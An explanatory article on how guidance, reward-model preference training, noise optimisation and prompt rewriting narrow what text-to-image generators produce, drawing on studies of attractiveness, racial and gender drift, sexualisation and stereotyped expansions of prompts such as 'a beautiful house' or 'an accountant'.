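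They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B, an open-weight image generator. They chose prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two variants at a weight of 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. For each prompt they generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at increasing weights, and an AI model sorted the results. As the weight rose, more pictures showed the variant that appeared when they removed the coarse structure from the starting noise, which was their practical stand-in for starting from nothing. Some pictures still showed the other variant at high weights, as the theory predicts.

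This is evidence both for narrowing and for a limit to it. The test covered poses and colours, so applying it to "beautiful" is an extrapolation. If the result carries over, a guided generator moves towards a central picture for the prompt as well as towards the look that captions favour, and these may be different houses. The theory also assumes that the clusters and the cloud have the same spread, which Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic.

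Developers often train a faster model to imitate a guided one in fewer steps, a process called distillation. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the faster model inherits any skew that guidance introduced.

### Preference training and the pooled rater

Many developers then train the generator further, using a reward model. In the standard formulation, training raises the average reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original, or base, generator. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution is

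p*(x) ∝ p_base(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where r(x) is the reward for picture x. A small β means a weak penalty, so small differences in reward have large effects. *REPA-G* (2026) uses a distribution of the same shape to steer a generator without retraining it, with similarity to a reference picture as the score.

The rewards come from human choices between pictures. Developers commonly fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

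P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer style A to style B. The fitted reward gap is then ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the base generator draws the two styles equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A against B after ideal training are e^(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, which means about 98 percent of the pictures are in style A.

The arithmetic is the same as for guidance, with 1/β in place of w. At β = 1, the trained generator would return A 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. The steps also compound. A base generator that already returned A 60 percent of the time, matching the captions in the example, would return it about 99 percent of the time after training.

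A 60–40 split among raters can arise in two ways. Every rater might find the choice close and pick A six times out of ten, or 60 percent of the raters might always choose A while the rest always choose B. Once the developers pool the choices, both cases produce the same record and the same reward gap. The formula has a term for each picture's score but none for the person judging. If the raters are in two camps, people in the smaller one get the style they like in fewer than 2 percent of pictures. A reward model fitted only to their choices would have pushed the generator toward that style.

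For a single picture, always returning A can be the best policy, because it pleases 60 percent of people. A generator that matched the 60–40 split would please only 52 percent, because it would sometimes show A to people who like B and B to people who like A. Variety helps when people see several pictures at once, but training that rewards one picture at a time doesn't account for this benefit. With four independent pictures drawn at 60–40, someone who likes B has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one B. After preference training at β = 0.1, the chance is below 7 percent.

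Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution exactly. Developers may stop early, combine several rewards or use methods with a different penalty, so the 98 percent figure is an illustration of the pull, not a measurement.

### Who the raters were and what they had to do

Reward models trained on human choices are also called preference models, and audits often examine the same few. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset collected through a web app where anonymous users typed their own prompts and chose between two pictures. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that the app told users to click the picture they "personally prefer". Raters for the Human Preference Score (HPS), now in its third version, were told to rank pictures by a mix of personal aesthetic appeal, image quality and fit to the prompt.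 *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that image quality took precedence over fit to the prompt in the data for version 2.

ImageReward's raters scored each picture for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the set. The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) also learned from many human comparisons. Several of these models began as versions of CLIP, so they combine CLIP's associations with the raters' choices.

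Mannering and colleagues asked whether people who judge the quality of a picture are really judging the looks of the person in it. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. All the faces were described as AI-generated, but half were photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated each face for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

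The two real photographs in each set give the clearest comparison, because neither has the flaws of a generated image. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions mentioned only fidelity, and the effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

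Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard like LMArena, a public site where users choose between pictures from two unnamed models. Such sites convert wins and losses into Elo ratings. The researchers compared the less attractive real faces, with an average attractiveness rating of 34, with the more attractive synthetic ones, with an average of 68. The synthetic faces led by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two in three comparisons.

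When Mannering and colleagues reversed the selection, the real faces led by only about 12 points. The two results are not directly comparable, because the gap in attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points instead of 34. They present the simulation as a case constructed to reveal a weakness, not as a measurement of error on any existing leaderboard. On a real leaderboard, a company could move up by making its faces more attractive without making its images any better.

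### From raters to scores

If raters prefer attractive faces, models trained on their choices should score those faces higher. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 celebrity photographs to strengthen or weaken one of 40 features at a time, including "young", "chubby", "wearing hat" and "attractive". They then used five preference models to score the 16,000 resulting pictures with the neutral caption "a photo of a face". For four of the models, "attractive" was the feature most strongly correlated with the score, with correlations of 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30.

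The two controls, CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, did not show this pattern, so the preference for attractive faces seems to come from the human choices. However, editing one feature can accidentally change others, and edits towards "attractive" may produce cleaner images. The researchers therefore checked HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs with attractiveness labels. The correlation was 0.35 in both, weaker than for the edited faces but still clear.

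ImageReward's lower figure may reflect its raters' instructions, which put less weight on personal taste, but this is a guess because the five models also differ in their training pictures and design. When an AI model wrote a specific caption for each face, the correlation disappeared for ImageReward and shrank for most of the others. A detailed caption gives the preference model much more to score besides looks than a prompt with an open word does.

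### Searching for the noise that scores highest

A correlation does not show what a score does to pictures once a system starts to maximise it. Noise optimisation provides a direct test. A generator turns a starting noise z and a prompt p into a picture G(z, p). The method leaves the generator alone and changes the noise, step by step, in whatever direction raises the reward R:

z ← z + η ∇[K(z) + λ R(G(z, p), p)]

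The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The number η sets the size of each step, λ sets the strength of the reward, and K keeps the noise close to the kind the generator normally receives. Both research groups used a version called ReNO, which works with generators that produce a picture in one step.

Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", with HPSv2.1 as the reward. They scored the results with a separate model trained on human labels to predict attractiveness from 0 to 1. Images from the generator PixArt-α averaged 0.15 before optimisation, so the generator had followed the prompt. After 20 steps they averaged 0.87. The average for SDXL-Turbo, another generator, rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

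HPSv2.1 sees both the prompt and the picture, and its score is meant to reflect how well they match. Yet on PixArt-α the average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 while the faces became the opposite of what the prompt described. "Unattractive" can mean different things, but the final faces don't fit the prompt by any plausible standard.

In a smaller run of 300 pictures, also with PixArt-α and HPSv2.1, attractiveness rose whether the prompt asked for an unattractive face, an attractive face or just a face. The faces also became younger, according to an automatic classifier. Sixty-one changed from male to female and three from female to male. When Mannering and colleagues retrained a face generator on PickScore for three rounds, its faces also became more attractive, younger and more feminine. Many faces that the classifier had labelled non-white became white.

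Abdel Magid and colleagues examined that last change by testing whether optimisation preserves a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. Generators rarely draw a Black woman for "a photo of a doctor", for example, so the researchers first searched for starting noises that produced one. They repeated the search for four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations, then optimised each noise for reward. To label the results, they compared each picture's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

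With either HPS or ImageReward as the reward, more than 80 percent of pictures of Black subjects ended up classified as White. Across all non-White groups, the share was 89 percent for HPS and 76 percent for ImageReward, compared with 36 percent for plain CLIP. The great majority of pictures that started out as White stayed that way.

Part of this drift could come from optimisation itself, since the search had found unusual noises and almost any optimisation might pull them back towards the doctor that the generator draws by default. But the large difference between CLIP and HPS suggests that the reward contributes a good deal. A reversed run suggests the same, because the non-White groups kept their apparent race better when the researchers minimised the reward.

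They also compared scores for sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. VQAScore, which uses an AI model to check whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, ranked White subjects highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. Using VQAScore to select pictures would therefore attach "trustworthy" to one group and "dishonest" to another.

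In a further experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues used full-length pictures of people in everyday situations, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. The prompts did not mention looks, clothing or sex. The researchers counted how often an automatic filter classified a picture as at least mildly sexual. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, and some of the pictures ended up showing nudity. The researchers acknowledge that the filter reflects somebody's standard of what is sexual, but they used the same filter for both sexes.

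The way PickScore was made probably explains this. Its raters were anonymous users who typed whatever prompts they liked and clicked on the images they preferred, and their choices became a general measure of quality. When a woman asks for a picture of herself on a bike, those choices shape the result.

Both groups' results show a loss of variety, but the direction of the gender shift depends on the reward model and the prompt. With HPSv2.1 and prompts for a face, pictures of men turned into pictures of women far more often than the reverse. With ImageReward and prompts for occupations, more than 39 percent of pictures of women ended up classified as male.

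### Correcting the scores

Mannering and colleagues also tried to repair the scores. Their rule is that a score should depend on attractiveness only if the prompt asks for it. The correction itself is simple:

corrected score = S + aA + b

S is the original score, A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, and a and b are two numbers to be fitted. The fitting minimises

(change in the scores)² + λ × I(A; corrected score)

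The term I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another and is zero if they are independent. λ now sets the weight given to independence relative to keeping the original scores. In effect, the correction lowers a picture's score in proportion to how attractive the face is.

The researchers generated 10,000 faces with each of five generators, fitted the two numbers on 1,000 of them and tested the result on the other 9,000. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. It also fell, to 0.11 or less, for every other pair of preference model and generator they tested.

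This shows that a known bias in a score can take little effort to reduce. The method requires a model that measures the bias, however, and the attractiveness predictor has learned the tastes of whoever labelled its training pictures. Subtracting its output removes only those people's idea of beauty from the score. Mannering and colleagues call the method a partial remedy because it does not change the raters' choices that produce the bias. They also tested it only on the scores of finished pictures, so it is unclear how much variety would return if a developer trained a generator on corrected scores.

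Each bias would also need its own correction. Of the five models, ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness, yet it was among the worst for racial drift. To correct a bias in how houses are scored, a developer would first have to know that the score favours villas, and nobody has a rough equivalent of the attractiveness predictor for houses.

### Asking for something unattractive

The same conflict between score and prompt arises beyond faces. *Position* tested it with pictures that are unattractive on purpose, as much satirical and experimental art is. The researchers took 300 plain scene descriptions and had an AI model add to each two to four qualities that rating guidelines treat as faults, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Generators then made one picture from the plain description and one from the altered prompt. Each reward model was given both pictures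 and the altered prompt, and had to give the higher score to the picture that fitted the prompt.

A large AI model supplied the correct answers, and human checks agreed well with them. CLIP chose correctly in 91 percent of cases and BLIP in 97 percent. Both models match pictures with text, and neither has had preference training. The preference models did worse, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The middle column repeats the correlations Mannering and colleagues found for edited faces.

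| Preference model | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Correct choices for unattractive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% |

HPSv3 did worse than random guessing, which would score about 50 percent. It usually gave the higher score to the conventional picture that didn't match the request. CLIP's result makes it unlikely that the prompts were too hard.

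The two columns do not vary together. PickScore has one of the strongest links with attractiveness but usually follows a request for something unattractive. A preference model can therefore supply a narrow default when the prompt does not specify a look and still follow a prompt that specifies a different one. The default matters more for open words because they leave the look unspecified.

*Position* also reports that Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while typical polished AI pictures score 10 to 15. About 10,000 other paintings averaged 5.86, which would have put human painters tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's own leaderboard of generators. BLIP matched the same paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so a model of that kind could recognise their subjects. The low scores matter less if HPSv3 is only meant to compare generated pictures with one another, but they become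 a problem when a developer uses it to train a generator that people will ask for paintings.

A test on photographs is more relevant to what users want. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and other effects, and generated a clean picture of each subject. On average, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher than the photograph, even though the prompt it received described the photograph's effect.

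How HPSv3's developers chose its training data helps explain such results. Raters first had to reach 80 percent agreement with professional artists. The developers then trained the model only on pairs of pictures for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 percent. This filter sensibly removes disagreement caused by careless clicking, but it also removes pairs on which attentive people differ.

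In the earlier example, pooling turned a 60–40 split between styles A and B into a modest reward gap. A filter like HPSv3's would probably drop that pair. The model would still have to score both styles, so it would extrapolate from pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. The data would then no longer show that a minority of users prefer the less popular style.

*Position* found the effect in generators too. DanceFlux is the open generator Flux Dev, further trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64 percent of cases, its picture for the altered prompt showed the requested faults no better than its picture for the plain description. It also drew happy faces on request but mostly failed to draw angry ones. Flux Dev did considerably better with angry faces.

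Other comparisons were less clear. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore made more conventionally attractive pictures than its base model but was not significantly worse at including the requested faults. Flux Krea, whose makers tuned it to their own taste instead of a general average, followed the prompts for unattractive pictures best in the Flux family. *Position* suggests that this may be because they started from a rawer version of the model and trained it less heavily, so the strength of the training may matter as much as whose taste it follows.

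### Open models and finished products

Nearly all of these experiments used generators with openly available weights, because noise optimisation needs the gradient of the reward through the generator. An outsider cannot compute that gradient for a product that only returns finished pictures. The largest shifts, from 0.15 to 0.87 in attractiveness and from Black to White in most pictures, come from such optimisation of one-step research models. They show which way a reward shifts pictures under strong optimisation. Ordinary users of commercial generators do not run ReNO, and the companies seldom disclose which reward models they use or how strongly they apply them.

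Preference training is common. In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation for the 18 open-weight models on LMArena's leaderboard for image generators. Ten had undergone some form of preference training and three had not. The documentation for the other five did not make this clear.

Google's Nano Banana, the one closed product that *Position* tested in full, behaved quite differently from DanceFlux. HPSv3 scored Nano Banana's pictures for the altered prompts 9.4 points lower than its pictures for the plain descriptions, compared with a drop of 1.1 points for DanceFlux. Nano Banana also reliably drew angry, fearful and sad faces. A polished product can evidently keep the ability to make something ugly on request. But those prompts described the picture in detail, including the lighting and mood. "A beautiful house" describes almost nothing, so a generator that follows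 instructions very well can still return the same villa each time.

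## How prompt rewriting replaces the word with a description

When a product uses prompt rewriting, a language model replaces "beautiful" with a specific description before sampling starts. If it turns "a beautiful house" into a paragraph about a stone cottage, the generator draws the cottage.

Developers have a language model rewrite prompts because detailed prompts tend to give better pictures, probably because many generators now train on long captions written by other models, so a three-word prompt is unlike most of their training data. But if the language model always changes "a beautiful house" to "a stone cottage", a generator that follows prompts well will always draw a stone cottage, even if it could have drawn many kinds of house from the original prompt.

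### An accountant acquires a tie

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of such expansions. In one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, expanded the prompt "an accountant" into a long description of a picture. The prompt contains no evaluative word, but the model added one by putting the accountant in "professional attire". It then revised the description, and the second version specified what the attire was.

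| Left open by "an accountant" | Added text | Norm that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | "tailored suit", "crisp white shirt", "tasteful tie" | Accountants wear Western men's business dress |
| Workplace | "bustling city skyline" through the window | Accountants work in city offices, not in the back room of a shop |
| Equipment | "leather-bound ledger" on a wooden desk | The job is traditional and well paid |
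| Manner | "focused gaze" | A good accountant looks absorbed in the work |
| Style of picture | "Ultra HD, 4K, cinematic composition" | A good picture looks like a film still |

The last phrase matches a fixed suffix in the example code for Qwen-Image, an image generator that Qwen (2025) released for anyone to use. "Tasteful" is itself an evaluative word, so what a tasteful tie looks like still depends on the image generator.

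The description calls the accountant "they" and never mentions gender, but the tie will still lead most readers to picture a man, and probably most generators to draw one. Other expansions stated gender outright. A home health aide became a woman in her late 40s, and a credit analyst became a young woman in a sleek black suit. The analyst's office also had a view of a bustling city skyline, as did an actuary's.

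These expansions were test material, but examples from products look similar. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* shows two rewrites of a prompt for a painting of a raccoon in "formal clothes" and a top hat. What counts as formal depends on the dress code, and both rewrites use the same one. One raccoon gets a tuxedo and the other a dapper suit, each with a crisp white shirt and a bow tie. One rewrite adds that the clothes have "elevated" the animal "to a higher class". A kimono can be just as formal, but the top hat in the prompt already pointed towards European evening dress, so this is a mild case.

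Rewriting can also add variety. Runware's *Prompt extension with Qwen Image 3.0*, a guide from a company that hosts image models, explains that the language model writes a new text for every request, so two identical requests give different pictures even with the same starting noise. But different wording can still express the same standard, as the two white shirts show. In another of Runware's examples, rewriting "a desert road" added a highway sign, a parked truck and cacti. The cacti ruled out the Sahara, because wild cacti grow almost only in the Americas.

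### Testing the language model's influence

Park and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, tested whether language models make the people in pictures less varied. Their 1,024 prompts start from 256 occupations, each at four levels of detail:

- the occupation alone, such as "a botanist"
- the occupation with one attribute, such as "an Asian botanist"
- the same with an activity, such as listening to music
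- a long expansion like the accountant's

Eight generators made ten pictures per prompt. Four of them, including Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, use an instruction-following language model to process the prompt. The other four use older kinds of text encoder. An AI model then judged the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people shown, and the researchers calculated a bias score for every attribute that the prompt had not specified:

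bias = |p − u| / (largest possible |p − u|)

Here p lists each category's share of the pictures, and u is the list in which all shares are equal. In the measure's usual form, the bars stand for straight-line distance. A score of 0 means every category is equally common, and a score of 1 means all the pictures fall into one category.

The generators with a language model were more skewed on average, at every level of detail. They also matched their prompts better. The researchers repeated the scoring with two other AI judges and published those results for six of the generators.

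| Generator | Instruction-following language model | Bias, judged by InternVL3 | Bias, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext | No | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA1.5 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.867 | 0.897 |

The two groups of generators were narrowly separated when InternVL3 scored them, but when GPT-4o was the judge, FLUX.1-Kontext was more skewed than SANA1.5. The generators differ in size, training data and much else, so a gap between the groups would not show that the language model caused it.

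Comparing one generator with itself gives better evidence. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has no instruction-following language model, so the researchers gave it descriptions that a separate language model had written. Its bias score, measured with InternVL3, was 0.773 for bare occupations and 0.861 for the long expansions. The score for the Large version rose from 0.756 to 0.841. Only the text had changed, so the added description must have caused the rise. However, the researchers used a single expansion for all ten pictures of each occupation. A product that wrote a new expansion each time might lose less variety.

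### Standing instructions

The language model in such a system follows standing instructions from the developer, called a system prompt. SANA1.5's system prompt calls for an "Enhanced prompt" with specific colours, shapes and textures. Qwen-Image's system prompt covers similar details and does not mention people. In both systems, the language model can pass its internal numbers to the generator instead of a finished paragraph. Park and colleagues therefore had a language model turn its processing of the prompt back into words, as a rough guide to what those numbers contain.

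With the default system prompt, these texts often contained words such as "he" or "woman", although the user had named only an occupation. Such words were much rarer without the system prompt, but removing it hardly reduced the bias in the pictures. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5, and SANA1.5's gender score rose slightly. Most of the skew must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the language model's own associations or the generator's training.

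The decoded text and the picture matched on demographic attributes in 64 percent of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that assumptions pass from the text to the picture, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If three-quarters of the texts described men and three-quarters of the pictures showed men, they would match about 63 percent of the time even if the two were unrelated.

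### FairPro

Park and colleagues also propose a remedy called FairPro. Before each picture is generated, the language model reads the user's prompt and looks for stereotypes that the default instructions might introduce. It then writes a new system prompt for that request, which should keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest, so "a male art teacher" stays male but need not be white.

FairPro lowered the average bias score from 0.902 to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 for SANA1.5. Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816. By the usual formula, that is roughly a change from 19 in 20 pictures showing the same gender to 17 in 20. Bias by age barely changed. Scores on a general test of prompt following stayed almost the same. The extra step took about 1.6 seconds, which adds 5 percent to the time Qwen-Image needs for a picture and 23 percent for SANA1.5, the faster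 model.

Simpler methods did worse. Using the same instruction to be fair for every prompt raised the bias scores of both generators. Rewriting the user's prompt instead of the system prompt had little effect. In one case it changed "a doctor" to "a healthcare professional in diverse settings" without specifying who the doctor is.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, using prompts chosen because Qwen-Image tended to produce stereotypes from them. They asked a language model to rewrite each prompt to make the picture less stereotypical. "A mover helping with relocation" became "a professional mover" dressed in work attire, so a rewrite meant to remove one assumption added an open word. The pictures were somewhat less stereotypical but matched their prompts less often, and a score combining both measures fell from 27.4 to 26.6 out of 100. When the researchers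 told the language model which stereotype to avoid, in this case that movers are men, the score rose to 36.0. But the same model wrote the rewrites and judged the pictures, and with a different judge the combined score did not improve significantly.

Their study also suggests that a generator follows some added details more reliably than others. In scenes where Qwen-Image always drew the stereotype by default, it followed explicit requests for the stereotype 97 percent of the time, but requests for the opposite only 54 percent of the time. When asked for "a woman mover", it drew a man in every sample. Prompt rewriting will therefore usually succeed when the added details match the generator's default, but may have no effect when they contradict it.

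### An even split is also a norm

The bias score treats an equal share for every category as the ideal. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the right distribution depends on context and remains an open question. Their score has seven ethnic categories, and no country's accountants are divided equally among them. It also has three gender categories, so a generator that drew equal numbers of men and women but nobody in the third category would still score 0.5 by the usual formula.

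As with the diversity score for British brick houses, a bad score does not necessarily mean narrowing. A generator would also score badly if it drew nine in ten nurses as women for a country where nine in ten nurses are women.

*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) measures bias differently. A language model writes many variations on a prompt, and the score compares the spread of the pictures with the spread of these texts. The score doesn't require equal shares, and it would work for houses as well as people. But if the language model describes every accountant as wearing a suit, the score will not count the suits in the pictures as a bias.

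Occupations are also a poor substitute for evaluative words, because a word like "accountant" does not express a judgment. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a search for readable prompts that produce the most skewed pictures, and reports that subtle changes of wording can amplify bias dramatically. That result applies to descriptive language generally, and rewriting adds a lot of it. Evidence about the evaluative words themselves has to come from other studies, such as Dinkar and colleagues' comparison of direct prompts with descriptions written by language models.

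### Who gets to read the rewrite

Prompt rewriting could make a norm easier to notice if users can see the rewritten prompt. They can read "tailored suit" and object to it, whereas hardly anyone can work out a standard of beauty from the numbers inside a reward model.

Early products often did not show the rewritten prompt. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, released in 2023, rewrote every prompt. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which covers the version Microsoft offered until March 2026, customers could not turn this off. The stated aims were safety and more diverse, higher-quality pictures. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a user who wanted a simpler picture added "Do not revise my prompt", but it made no difference.

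AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, came across the same practice in a test before the 2024 European elections. *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* (Kayser-Bril, 2024) reports on 8,700 pictures from DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The prompts, in English and German, named German candidates without describing them. DALL·E 3 turned a German sentence about Hannah Neumann giving a speech into an English one about "a blonde female politician". It expanded a short prompt about Martin Häusling at dinner into a paragraph in which a "Caucasian male" sits with two men and two women, each of a different ethnicity, such as Hispanic or South Asian.

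Programmers could read these texts through the API, the interface for calling the model from their own software. People using the ordinary interface saw only the image of a mixed group at dinner and had no way of knowing that a language model had specified each person's ethnicity, in categories more common in the United States than in Germany. The test did not measure whether such corrections make biases worse, although the article's title says they do. Kayser-Bril chose not to count stereotypes because software that guesses age, gender and race would have added its own biases.

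Current documentation is more open, at least for programmers. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, the guide to its GPT Image 2.5 models, a chat model automatically revises the prompt when it calls the image tool, and the revised text comes back with the picture. In the guide's example, the revision adds "cute and friendly" and "heartwarming" to a request for a cat hugging an otter. The passage on revision does not mention a way to turn it off.

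Google Cloud lets programmers turn off rewriting for its Imagen models but warns that picture quality may suffer. It returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, which would include short requests such as "a beautiful house". In Google's web console, users can also ask for a rewrite and edit it before making a picture, so they could remove an unwanted detail such as a tuxedo.

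Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Image API reference* also describes rewriting as on by default and says it can be turned off. Programmers can either wait for the picture or submit a job and collect the result later. The reference recommends waiting in most cases, but Alibaba Cloud states elsewhere that only submitted jobs return the rewritten prompt. People using an app built on any of these services will see the rewritten prompt only if the app's maker shows it.

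## What "beautiful" and "ugly" produce

The simplest way to test what "beautiful" produces in a generator is to put the word in a prompt and count what appears. In early tests, the images looked much alike. Pratyusha Kalluri, one of the researchers behind the 2023 finding on "an attractive person", said in Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* that the people Stable Diffusion drew were "all light-skinned". *AI beauty*, a project that sent several generators the same request for a "beautiful woman", described the images as "strikingly similar" across models.

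Such a test needs a comparison prompt. For its 2024 article *What AI thinks a beautiful woman looks like*, The Washington Post asked three generators for "a full length portrait photo of a normal woman". According to The Persistent, all the resulting women were thin and 98 percent had light skin, though 40 percent had wrinkles and grey hair. If "normal" women are always thin too, the thinness of "beautiful" women is little evidence of the word's effect.

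The Persistent described most of the "ugly" women as falling into two groups. Some were good-looking by most people's standards, with slightly messy hair. Others were grotesque, with hollow cheekbones and eyes as far apart as a cartoon alien's. A few were old and unkempt. Hardly any had the plain faces that are common in real life.

### A vocabulary of good and bad features

Dinkar and colleagues tested beauty feature by feature. They listed features such as lips, noses, skin and body type, partly from dermatology sources, and asked the language model GPT-4 for positive, negative and neutral adjectives for each.

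| Feature | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lips | full, plump | thin, chapped | narrow, broad |
| Nose | straight, petite | hooked, flat | broad, pointed |
| Hair | silky, voluminous | frizzy, greasy | curly, short |
| Body | toned, slender | pudgy, bony | average, pear-shaped |

In this study, a "negative" feature is one that GPT-4 listed as negative, so the lists already contain a standard of beauty. The negative features include greasy hair, which anyone can wash, but also a flat nose, which people are born with and which is ordinary in many parts of the world. The sorting is also inconsistent, since "stocky" is negative in one list and neutral in another.

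Adding "man", "woman" or "non-binary person" gave 1,496 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt through two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, then did the same with a longer version written by a language model. This produced 5,984 pictures. Sixty UK social media users aged 20 to 35, recruited as women or non-binary people, rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three people judging each one.

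In 86.5 percent of the ratings, the person had one of the three lightest skin types on a six-step scale, and in 74 percent the person looked between 18 and 34. Raters agreed well on both skin type and age. They placed 22 percent of pictures on the sexualised half of a six-point scale, although Freepik had trained its F-Lite model only on pictures labelled safe for work.

These figures cover all the rated prompts, including "a man with grey hair", so they describe the people these generators draw in general. Measuring the effect of positive words requires comparing positive, negative and neutral prompts.

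The two routes did not differ significantly on any of the eight questions that raters answered. This can be consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that long descriptions made pictures more skewed, because Dinkar and colleagues compared average ratings, while Park and colleagues measured how evenly the pictures were spread over categories. For example, a description can make everyone in the pictures the same age without changing the average age.

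### A doubtful result about sexualised pictures

In Dinkar and colleagues' detailed comparisons, for both men and women, pictures made with negative prompts differed significantly in sexualisation from those made with neutral prompts, but not from those made with positive ones. For non-binary people, sexualisation did not differ significantly between the three kinds of prompt. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that negative features, such as frizzy hair, led to more sexualised pictures whatever the person's gender.

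Even the direction of the difference is uncertain. The researchers used statsmodels, a statistics toolkit that normally reports the second group's average minus the first's. If their table follows that convention, the neutral prompts scored higher for sexual content, which is the opposite of what their text reports. The same problem affects their finding that non-binary people generated from negative prompts looked especially young, but not the overall shares for skin, age and sexual content. Each group's average rating would show which direction is correct.

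### Features that go missing

Dinkar and colleagues also expected that generators would tend not to draw features that people regard as unattractive, and some of their pictures fit this. "A woman with narrow lips" produced women with fuller lips, and "a man with deep wrinkles" produced men with no visible wrinkles when the generators received the prompt directly. But the ratings did not clearly support the expectation, because how well a picture matched its prompt did not depend significantly on whether the feature was positive or negative, although the effect differed between genders.

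In *AI beauty*, when the prompt asked for a woman with a wide nose, fewer than a quarter of the portraits showed a realistically wider one. In many of the rest the nose was no wider, and others were cartoons. As with the "ugly" women, a feature outside the usual range was either missing or exaggerated.

A technique called negative prompting can remove features deliberately. The user supplies a second prompt that lists what the picture should not contain. In the usual version, this list replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

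guided noise = ε(x, n) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)]

Here n is the negative prompt, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The sampler now moves away from pictures that fit n instead of away from pictures in general. It aims at the distribution

p(x) × p(c | x)^w / p(n | x)^(w − 1)

so a picture loses probability according to how likely it is to have the caption n.

Suppose two kinds of face, A and B, are equally common and fit the main prompt equally well. Captions call 1 percent of A faces and 2 percent of B faces "ugly". With an empty negative prompt, the generator would draw both equally often. With "ugly" as the negative prompt and a guidance weight of 5, the odds of A against B become 2^4, or 16 to 1. Type B falls from half of the pictures to about 6 percent, even though 98 percent of B faces have captions without the word "ugly". Real samplers only approximate this distribution,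 as they do with ordinary guidance.

Developers and model makers publish lists of words to use in negative prompts, which specify what to leave out of an image. Dinkar and colleagues found that the list suggested for F-Lite includes "deformed", "missing limbs" and "disfigured face", and that the list for another model, Realistic Vision, includes "ugly", "morbid" and "gross proportions". Many of these entries are meant to prevent drawing errors, such as a person with three arms. But "missing limbs" also describes an amputee, and "disfigured face" describes someone with burn scars. A user who copies such a list to get better-drawn hands may unintentionally exclude these people.

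Dinkar and colleagues did not use negative prompts in their tests, so negative prompts can't explain the missing wrinkles and narrow lips in their results. They also did not measure how much the technique changes the people in everyday pictures.

### Who stands for ugliness

Commercial products with safety training may treat "ugly" differently from open models. In *Draw an Ugly Person*, Kwon, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini in April 2025. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT for characteristics associated with ugliness and kept the 13 most frequent. Most describe character, such as "arrogant", "cruel" and "dishonest", and only a few, such as "asymmetrical", describe looks.

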